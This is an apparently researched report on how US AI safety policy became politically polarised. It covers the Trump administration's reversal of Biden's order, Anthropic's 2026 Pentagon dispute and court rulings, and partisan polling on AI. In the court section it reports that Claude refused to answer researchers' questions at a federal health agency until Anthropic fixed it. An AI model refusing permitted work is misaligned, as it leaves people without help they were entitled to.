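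In a manifesto that October, Andreessen went further in joining safety to content moderation. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduced the manifesto's list of hostile ideas, which included "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the name technology companies use for the departments that moderate content. The list thus grouped the fear of human extinction with the deletion of offensive posts as parts of one campaign "against technology and against life".

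Trump took up the censorship charge within two months of Biden's order. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel the order on his first day and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). Republicans then put the repeal into their platform, released on 8 July 2024 (Leighton, 2024, *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech*). The party called the order "dangerous", said that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and proposed instead AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" (R Street Institute, *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*).

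The Republicans' weakest claim was the one linking Biden's order to speech. Biden named disinformation as a harm and asked for guidance on labelling content made with AI. But labelling content does not remove it, and the order's main duties concerned test results, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The Republican platform did not specify which ideas were left-wing.

### From the repeal to "woke AI"

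Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025. According to the legal database Counsel Stack, he revoked Biden's order through section 2(ggg) of another order, which made it the 59th item in a long list of cancellations. Three days later he signed a replacement, which directs his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) argues mainly on economic grounds that Biden's requirements were burdensome and threatened American leadership. The replacement order also called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which belongs to the other line of attack.

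That February, Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," as quoted by Platformer. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, repeating Andreessen's cartel charge. In the same speech, he promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". By then, he and the researchers who study AI-enabled authoritarianism were using similar words for different dangers.

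Officials brought this partisan view of AI safety into technical work. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the government had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with the AI Safety Institute and had told them to prioritize reducing ideological bias. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators.

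The institute's record gives this charge almost no support. It had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models and was working with Scale AI on evaluation. AI Now, which wanted a stronger regulator, complains that such work was voluntary and led by industry. Because companies took part by choice, the institute had little power to limit anyone, and the agreements did not involve deciding what chatbots may say.

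On 23 July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, and Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it named diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an ideology to keep out. Blaze Media's sympathetic article *Trump's AI plan prioritizes innovation over regulation* (2025) links these policies to the turn away from AI safety. It opens by declaring the "Biden-era obsession" with AI safety over, treats the renaming of the institute as a symbol of the change, and then describes a ban on contracts with developers whose models show ideological bias, "particularly DEI".

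Yet the plan was less hostile to safety than that article suggests. Leicht, who has criticised both safety advocates and the administration, thinks it "genuinely delivers on some safety-relevant topics", though not enough by the advocates' standards. Conservative readers heard that safety was finished, but the administration had kept part of the safety agenda and dropped the word.

### Sacks against Anthropic and the "doomers"

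After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of AI, David Sacks, the AI czar, responded in autumn 2025 by alleging regulatory capture through fearmongering. According to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), Sacks called Anthropic "left-wing" and accused it of keeping Democratic-aligned staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda".

The point about staff had some basis, since Anthropic had hired people from Biden's White House. The charge of a hidden strategy is harder to credit. Anthropic openly endorsed SB 53, a California law that makes large developers report on safety, and was the only major AI company to do so. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) says its reporter had heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech weeks earlier and took it for a genuine account of his reservations. It adds that a truly sophisticated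 strategy would be unlikely to involve making powerful enemies. Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about policy. Sacks wanted looser controls on selling advanced chips to China, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to Capitol Hill to support a ban. He appeared there with Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat whom conservatives particularly dislike, which probably made relations worse.

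In November Sacks widened the charge to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, explains that Sacks was drawing on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. She traced more than $1 billion of their funding to a few donors, chiefly Open Philanthropy, but also Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks argued that this money had turned Americans against AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

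Weiss-Blatt's figure covers everything the donors spent on studying or reducing the risk, so it doesn't measure a publicity campaign. The poll doesn't show one either, because China and the United States differ in too many ways for one comparison to isolate the effect of a few foundations. Sacks would have needed to show that American opinion moved as the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy said that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of the risks and described the work it funds as nonpartisan. Still, a few donors do pay for much of the field, and it is fair to ask about that, but it doesn't make the field's warnings wrong.

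### Why the label stuck

One explanation is that advocates caused this themselves by taking their proposals to the administration in power. Biden adopted some of them, and Republicans then rejected a subject on which they had held no firm view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to a president trying to make AI law by decree. RAND's part in the order fits this account. But the accusation predates the order, which gave critics a Democratic president's policy to aim it at. Andreessen was writing about thought police almost five months before Biden signed the order, and advocates had been talking to Republican offices all along.

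Industry resisted safety regulation for its own reasons. AI Now notes that Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. In 2024 much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required documentation and review from makers of the largest models. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to oppose the bill, and he vetoed it. The decisive resistance in California came from Democrats, so industry pressure can defeat a safety bill without making it partisan. AI safety became more politicised afterwards, when Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened an investigation in April 2025 into an AI nonprofit's use of public money.

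Leicht's explanation addresses why Sacks went after safety advocates in particular, which the first two leave open. The tech right, meaning investors and officials allied with the Republican Party who favour rapid AI development and light regulation, has louder enemies than effective altruists. Populists who worry about jobs and children are more hostile to the technology, but they include powerful Republicans, and attacking them would start a fight inside the party. "There are no effective altruists in the GOP, no AI safety senators," Leicht writes, so safety advocates are a politically safe target. He also admits other causes, including quarrels within Silicon Valley and the advocates' own mistakes, such as hasty political alignments.

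His claim about senators is slightly too strong, since Hawley had endorsed a licensing plan. Leicht regards such commitments as incidental, and a senator in Hawley's position didn't have to answer to safety advocates as he might to churches or unions. A reader commenting on *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* thought that press coverage of Washington treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as strange and possibly sinister. If that is right, advocates were easy to attack partly because they looked unfamiliar.

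The last explanation is that new presidents cancel their predecessors' work. This fits well with Biden's AI order being 59th on the list of repeals. It doesn't explain why the party platform singled out the order for repeal during the campaign, or why Sacks was still attacking a "Biden AI agenda" ten months after the repeal, when he and Anthropic were actually disputing a state law and chip exports.

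Andreessen, an investor who later supported Trump, worked out the language before any prominent Republican office-holder used it in a speech. That timing seems to deserve more weight than it usually gets. It fits Zaller's later view that groups within a party's coalition supply many of its positions. It also suggests that Republicans would have heard AI safety described as a left-wing cartel even if Biden had never signed an order, though perhaps later and with less effect.

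### Would Republican co-sponsors have helped?

Advocates argued about this in 2025. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for safety laws. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a LessWrong post, he said that staying bipartisan was not very difficult. He recommended that advocates endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties, hire staff from whichever party they lack, and check that open letters insult neither side. He thought roughly four hours of training per person would deal with the rest, mostly by teaching people to stop comparing AI to global warming and COVID at work.

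A commenter replied that the damage had already happened and had little to do with manners. In the commenter's view, advocates had created lasting Republican opposition simply by offering technocratic proposals to the people in office, who happened to be Democrats. Another reader doubted that the opposition was lasting. He thought Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and said some of them were already backing protection for AI whistleblowers.

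Green-Lowe agreed with the second reader. In 2025 he had found Republican congressional staff open to reducing catastrophic risk and waiting to learn the administration's position. But he also thought advocates had been careless to push for an executive order, which cannot have co-sponsors. He thought the benefit was too small to justify the risk, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. The first commenter replied that many people had not expected Congress to act soon, which made an order attractive to anyone who thought time was short. He also argued that companies have a strong reason to avoid bad results if they have to report them.

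A Republican co-sponsor would not have stopped tech companies from lobbying against a serious safety bill. Green-Lowe argues in the same post that opposition will appear whenever someone introduces one, and he counts 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone. A co-sponsor could still make it awkward for the party to call the bill left-wing, which is a narrower benefit but the relevant one here. Neither side showed how often this works, and this episode can't settle the question because Congress passed no such bill to compare with the order. Green-Lowe's own group had followed his advice and was appealing for money to avoid closing, but its usual donors' failure to renew their support is evidence about funding for advocacy, not about whether Republicans were listening.

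### After Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. Casey Newton of Platformer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described in May how quickly officials changed their tone. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies and was discussing a formal government review of new models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to theirs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose standards Lutnick had dismissed less than a year earlier, would examine those models.

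In September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The administration had mocked the subject but was now asking companies to let outsiders check them. It could not enforce what it asked for, whereas Biden's order had required companies to share their test results.

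This looks something like the sign of reflexive opposition described earlier, where an administration cancels a safeguard and later restores it under another name. It would also make sense if officials had simply learned more about the danger. Platformer attributes the change to Mythos, and the timing supports that, because the White House acted soon after seeing what the model could do. Both explanations could be true, since officials could have dropped the safeguard partly because it was Biden's and brought back a version of it once they saw the danger.

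The episode supports the forum reader who called Republican opposition weak, at least on testing models. The label took about two years to form, and a single model was enough to make the White House act contrary to it. But the old hostility survived in dealings with particular people. While some officials worked to get Anthropic's model into more agencies, the administration was in court defending its attempt to designate the company a supply-chain risk, which stemmed from a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The word "safety" did not return either, and it appears in neither the institute's name nor the accord's. An advocate who wants Republican support in 2026 may find it easier to get the policy adopted than to get it described as AI safety.

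Mythos frightened officials because an enemy might use it against the United States, and testing it protects the government. Safeguards against the abuse of power would limit how a president may use AI, so no new model is likely to make the White House want them for the same reason. Some critics of the proposed reviews feared that officials would block the release of models they considered "woke", or use approval to extract favours from companies. Safety review would then be a tool of censorship, as these officials had earlier alleged.

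## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the United States military use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. Both uses worry people who study AI-enabled authoritarianism, because the first would make it easy to watch political opponents and the second would remove soldiers who might refuse an order. Anthropic named no party in its objection, but the next day President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company". The episode is a direct test of whether someone can state a limit on authoritarian uses of AI without being treated as partisan.

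### The terms in dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the negotiations in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded the two uses. These exclusions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon raised no security objection to the exclusions for two years. It gave the company a top-secret clearance and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

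That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI permits kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, a promise to obey it offers little protection. For instance, an agency may lawfully collect scattered pieces of information about one person, and an AI system could combine such information for millions of people.

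Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". That month Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), ordered officials in a memorandum to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The memorandum promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism".

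### From refusal to designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

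Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. But he said that in a few cases AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree to the terms.

Trump replied on social media the following afternoon. Besides the "woke" charge, he wrote of "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and of wanting a veto over military operations. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from doing business with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, accused Anthropic of bringing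 politics into national security work, saying it stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize" it.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. He relied on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave reasons for distrusting Anthropic. These included its insistence on its terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in an operation. The operation seems to have been the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

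### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Early order | Lin suspended the government's measures, 26 March | Judges refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
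| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Last reported position | Permanent injunction | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff (2026) live-blogged Lin's hearing on 30 July. The government's lawyer would not say whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access models the military was already running. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and said the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

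The Washington judges applied a broader statute. Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, wrote that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company meant well, but Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to the California record, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem.

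The two courts also disagreed about motive. Lin pointed out that nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and that the punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Katsas was discussing Anthropic's general advocacy, while Lin focused mainly on its public criticism of the Pentagon's terms. Lin was also judging Trump's post and Hegseth's ban on outside business, which went much further than the designation Katsas upheld.

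Judge Karen Henderson dissented in Washington, reading the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The judges did not divide strictly by party. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* notes, and Joe Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson was also a Republican appointee, chosen by George H. W. Bush.

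On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

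Meanwhile, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described in September the military's fast-tracked move to other suppliers. Other parts of the government still use Anthropic's technology. On 1 December, *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026), from a Hong Kong technology site, reported that approved public-sector cybersecurity teams could now use Claude Mythos 5.2 on a government cloud service.

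### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's supporters argue that in a democracy, voters can choose and remove the people who decide how the country fights, whereas nobody elects the head of a software company. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology is a danger even if it means no harm. People who worry about power concentration should take this argument seriously, because a company with a veto over military decisions would itself hold too much power.

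The Pentagon also had a practical complaint. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond its usage rules, but even a rare call might be unacceptable to a commander in the middle of an operation.

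Officials denied wanting the uses Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and its objection was to a supplier setting them. That position is reasonable for a customer but uncomfortable for anyone afraid of a future government, because what counts as "lawful" can change when officials reinterpret the law or Congress rewrites it.

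The democratic argument justifies hiring a different supplier. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do that, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch. But the argument doesn't justify telling contractors to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to the military, or Trump's threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful while agencies phased Claude out.

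Michael still held his position in November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those claims go beyond the two restrictions in the court record.

### Anthropic's case, and its money

Anthropic refused to sell its product for two uses it thought the product unfit for and accepted nearly everything else the military wanted, a narrower position than its opponents described. The surveillance restriction was also an attempt to secure by contract a protection that Congress had not put into law. Elected legislators would be better placed than a company to decide this, but they had not done so, and the Pentagon's clause would not have provided the protection.

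Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake. It told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November and raised $81.3 billion, the most ever raised in a stock-market listing. Refusing the contract was expensive, but Anthropic sells itself partly on a reputation for caution, so the refusal may have won it customers as well as lost them. The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had done no damage. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had suspended the measures by then.

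Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. In a memorandum to staff, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. So Amodei thought the dispute was partly about party loyalty, although he did not say so in his public statement. The memorandum can't have caused the "woke" label, because it was published five days after Trump's post.

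### Who took which side

The docket that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces shows who filed briefs in the Washington case. On Anthropic's side were:

- Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, jointly with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank
- the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in a joint brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital privacy, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group
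- the American Civil Liberties Union, which is closer to the left
- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity
- Leon Panetta, a Democratic former defence secretary, along with former service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians

Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed the only brief supporting the Pentagon in the April round. When the institute later opposed a rehearing, it cited Anthropic's warnings about dangerous AI, which the company had made to promote AI safety, as evidence against the company, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

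This list shows that some prominent people on the right did not follow Trump's lead, but it is weaker evidence of support for the limits themselves. Many of these groups defend free speech or fair procurement and would object to such a punishment whatever the company had refused. The trade associations that backed Anthropic told the court that their members feared similar treatment. The employees addressed the subject more directly in their brief, warning that the government's actions would chill professional debate about catastrophic misuse of AI.

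Conservative media did not all back Anthropic either. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) agreed with Hegseth that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Steve Bannon, a populist former Trump strategist who distrusts technology companies, complained about Michael's CNBC interview, but mainly because it came while Anthropic's newly listed shares were falling.

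### How far the wording mattered

Amodei's statement of 26 February followed much of the advice that 80,000 Hours and Davidson give. It concerned uses of AI, accused no politician, and deferred to the Pentagon on military decisions. The label came anyway, so neutral wording doesn't guarantee that people will see a statement as neutral. Winga's explanation, that experts had strayed into partisan politics, fits this episode poorly, since Anthropic was talking about the limits of its own product. It fits the January essay a little better, because a call to prevent abuses "within democracies" could easily sound like a comment on the administration then in office.

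But the label could have other explanations than Anthropic's wording. Anthropic had publicly defied a deadline, and Hegseth would probably have been angry however politely it had done so. Sacks had been calling the company left-wing since the previous autumn, and it gave money in the midterm campaign, so it did not start with a neutral reputation. Trump's officials had also been using "woke" against AI companies since 2025, and may have applied it to Anthropic mainly because it disobeyed.

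OpenAI is the closest comparison. Its contracts with the Pentagon also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that is accurate, the government can accept limits on these subjects without denouncing the company that asks for them. OpenAI said companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which may have made its limits easier to accept. The comparison is still weak because the description of the contracts is OpenAI's own, its limits may be looser than Anthropic's or let officials interpret them, and Amodei thought political loyalty explained the difference in treatment.

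A single dispute with a large contract at stake isn't enough to separate these causes or to show that neutral wording never works. A researcher who publishes a paper on surveillance isn't refusing the government anything, and officials might ignore the paper. Finding out how much wording matters would require comparing Anthropic with companies that refused the same terms quietly, and no such refusal is on the public record.

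## Have American voters divided by party over AI?

Trump and his officials have called AI safety and Anthropic left-wing, but voters are much less divided over AI. Large majorities of Democrats and Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control. They disagree more about how fast the technology is moving and how much it matters to stay ahead of China. Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans, a reversal from 2023.

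### The polls of 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 on whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans chose "too fast". That 22-point gap is wider than the one Gallup found on climate change in 2000, but more than half of each party chose "too fast".

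The pollsters also asked how important it was for the government to pursue each of several aims. About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans rated both aims that highly. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment.

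Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. When an Associated Press-NORC poll asked who would handle it better, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party, 23 per cent chose the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side was better equipped, according to the Daily Sabah's longer version of the Associated Press story. In a Fox News (2026) poll in April, 51 per cent of registered voters preferred the Democrats on AI and 46 per cent the Republicans. Almost everyone in that poll picked a party, whereas the Associated Press-NORC poll let people answer "neither". Many of the voters in the Fox poll probably had only a slight preference.

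Wording matters just as much when pollsters bring in China. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach that managed the risks, and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, two-thirds of voters in a poll by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and Harris put safe use ahead of competing with China (Stagwell, *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll*, 2026). That same month, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Respondents split, even though 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

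Support for caution thus seems to shrink as its drawbacks become more explicit. Politico also found that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise the lead over other countries, which is the argument Trump makes against slowing down.

*Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. Stagwell put support for a "bipartisan" agency at 74 per cent, but that word implies that the agency is not the other party's project, whereas a real bill would have a named sponsor.

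Two polls came closer to the subject of AI-enabled authoritarianism. One, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more AI regulation, found that 76 per cent of Americans opposed letting the government force AI companies to provide unrestricted access for surveilling citizens. A writer for Common Dreams, a progressive site, reported the result during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and claimed that opposition crossed party lines, but gave no figures by party. The group had an interest in a high number, and few people will endorse "unrestricted" access that a government obtains by force. The result still suggests that Anthropic's restriction on surveillance was not an eccentric position.

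In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 per cent of adults thought AI companies were trying to use the technology to give themselves more power. Many adults could therefore be receptive to warnings about AI executives, though CBS did not ask whether the companies were likely to succeed.

### Which questions divide the parties

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organisation, asked in June how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. The table lists its result with others that pollsters broke down by party. The two May results come from Fox News (2026), whose polls are run jointly by a Democratic firm and a Republican firm.

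| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 points | AP and NORC |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 points | Pew Research Center |
| The United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries (May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 points | Fox News |
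| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years (June 2026) | 75% | 68% | 7 points | Pew Research Center |
| Regulation should put the public interest first (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 points | Fox News |

The partisan gaps are wide on America's place in the world and the pace of AI development, where Trump has taken loud positions, and narrow on harms that AI might do to ordinary people. This pattern comes from only a handful of questions, but it suggests that advocates keep more Republican support when they talk about control and accountability than when they ask the country to slow down.

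The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania found similar agreement on regulation in general. In its survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. But people who gave that answer may want quite different rules. For example, one may be a parent worried about chatbots and another a researcher worried about military AI.

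### The parties have changed places

Most polls on AI ask slightly different questions, so comparing one year's with another's says little about change. Pew has asked the same question every year since 2021, namely whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these shares for "more concerned than excited", counting independents with the party they lean towards:

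| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 points |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 points |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 point |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The gap between the parties narrowed until 2025 and then reversed, though it was smaller in 2026 than in 2023. The parties moved 20 points relative to one another in three years, and 16 of those points came after 2024, when Trump won back the presidency. The parties' expectations about jobs reversed in the same way. In 2024 Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

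Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for almost all of this change. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats, fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, and barely changed among moderates in both parties. Zaller's model predicts something like this, because strong liberals and conservatives tend to follow politics more closely than moderates.

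The reversal has other possible explanations. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, but its yearly figures compare the parties as groups and do not follow individuals, so Republican concern would fall if worried Republicans stopped calling themselves Republicans, even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Republican concern had also begun to fall by 2024, while Biden was still president. And liberals had their own reasons to worry more, such as the electricity and water that data centres use. But The Washington Times (2026) reported a survey on corporate reputations in which 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats had become more positive about AI over the past year, and it linked the shift to an administration that promotes the technology. The change of president seems the most likely single cause because the dates match so closely.

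### What local officials thought

Voters may agree about a danger and still disagree about what the government should do. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, tested this among elected county, town and city officials. They surveyed 524 officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and a different 504 in 2023, after it. Hatz is at Uppsala University in Sweden, and her three co-authors have ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI, an AI policy research group.

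Of the officials who answered, 83 per cent thought AI would increase surveillance where they lived, and 53 per cent thought it would weaken American democracy. There was no statistically significant difference between the parties on either question. Republicans and Democrats differed reliably on only two of the effects in the survey. Republicans were somewhat more pessimistic about what AI would do to physical health and quality of life, but both gaps were small.

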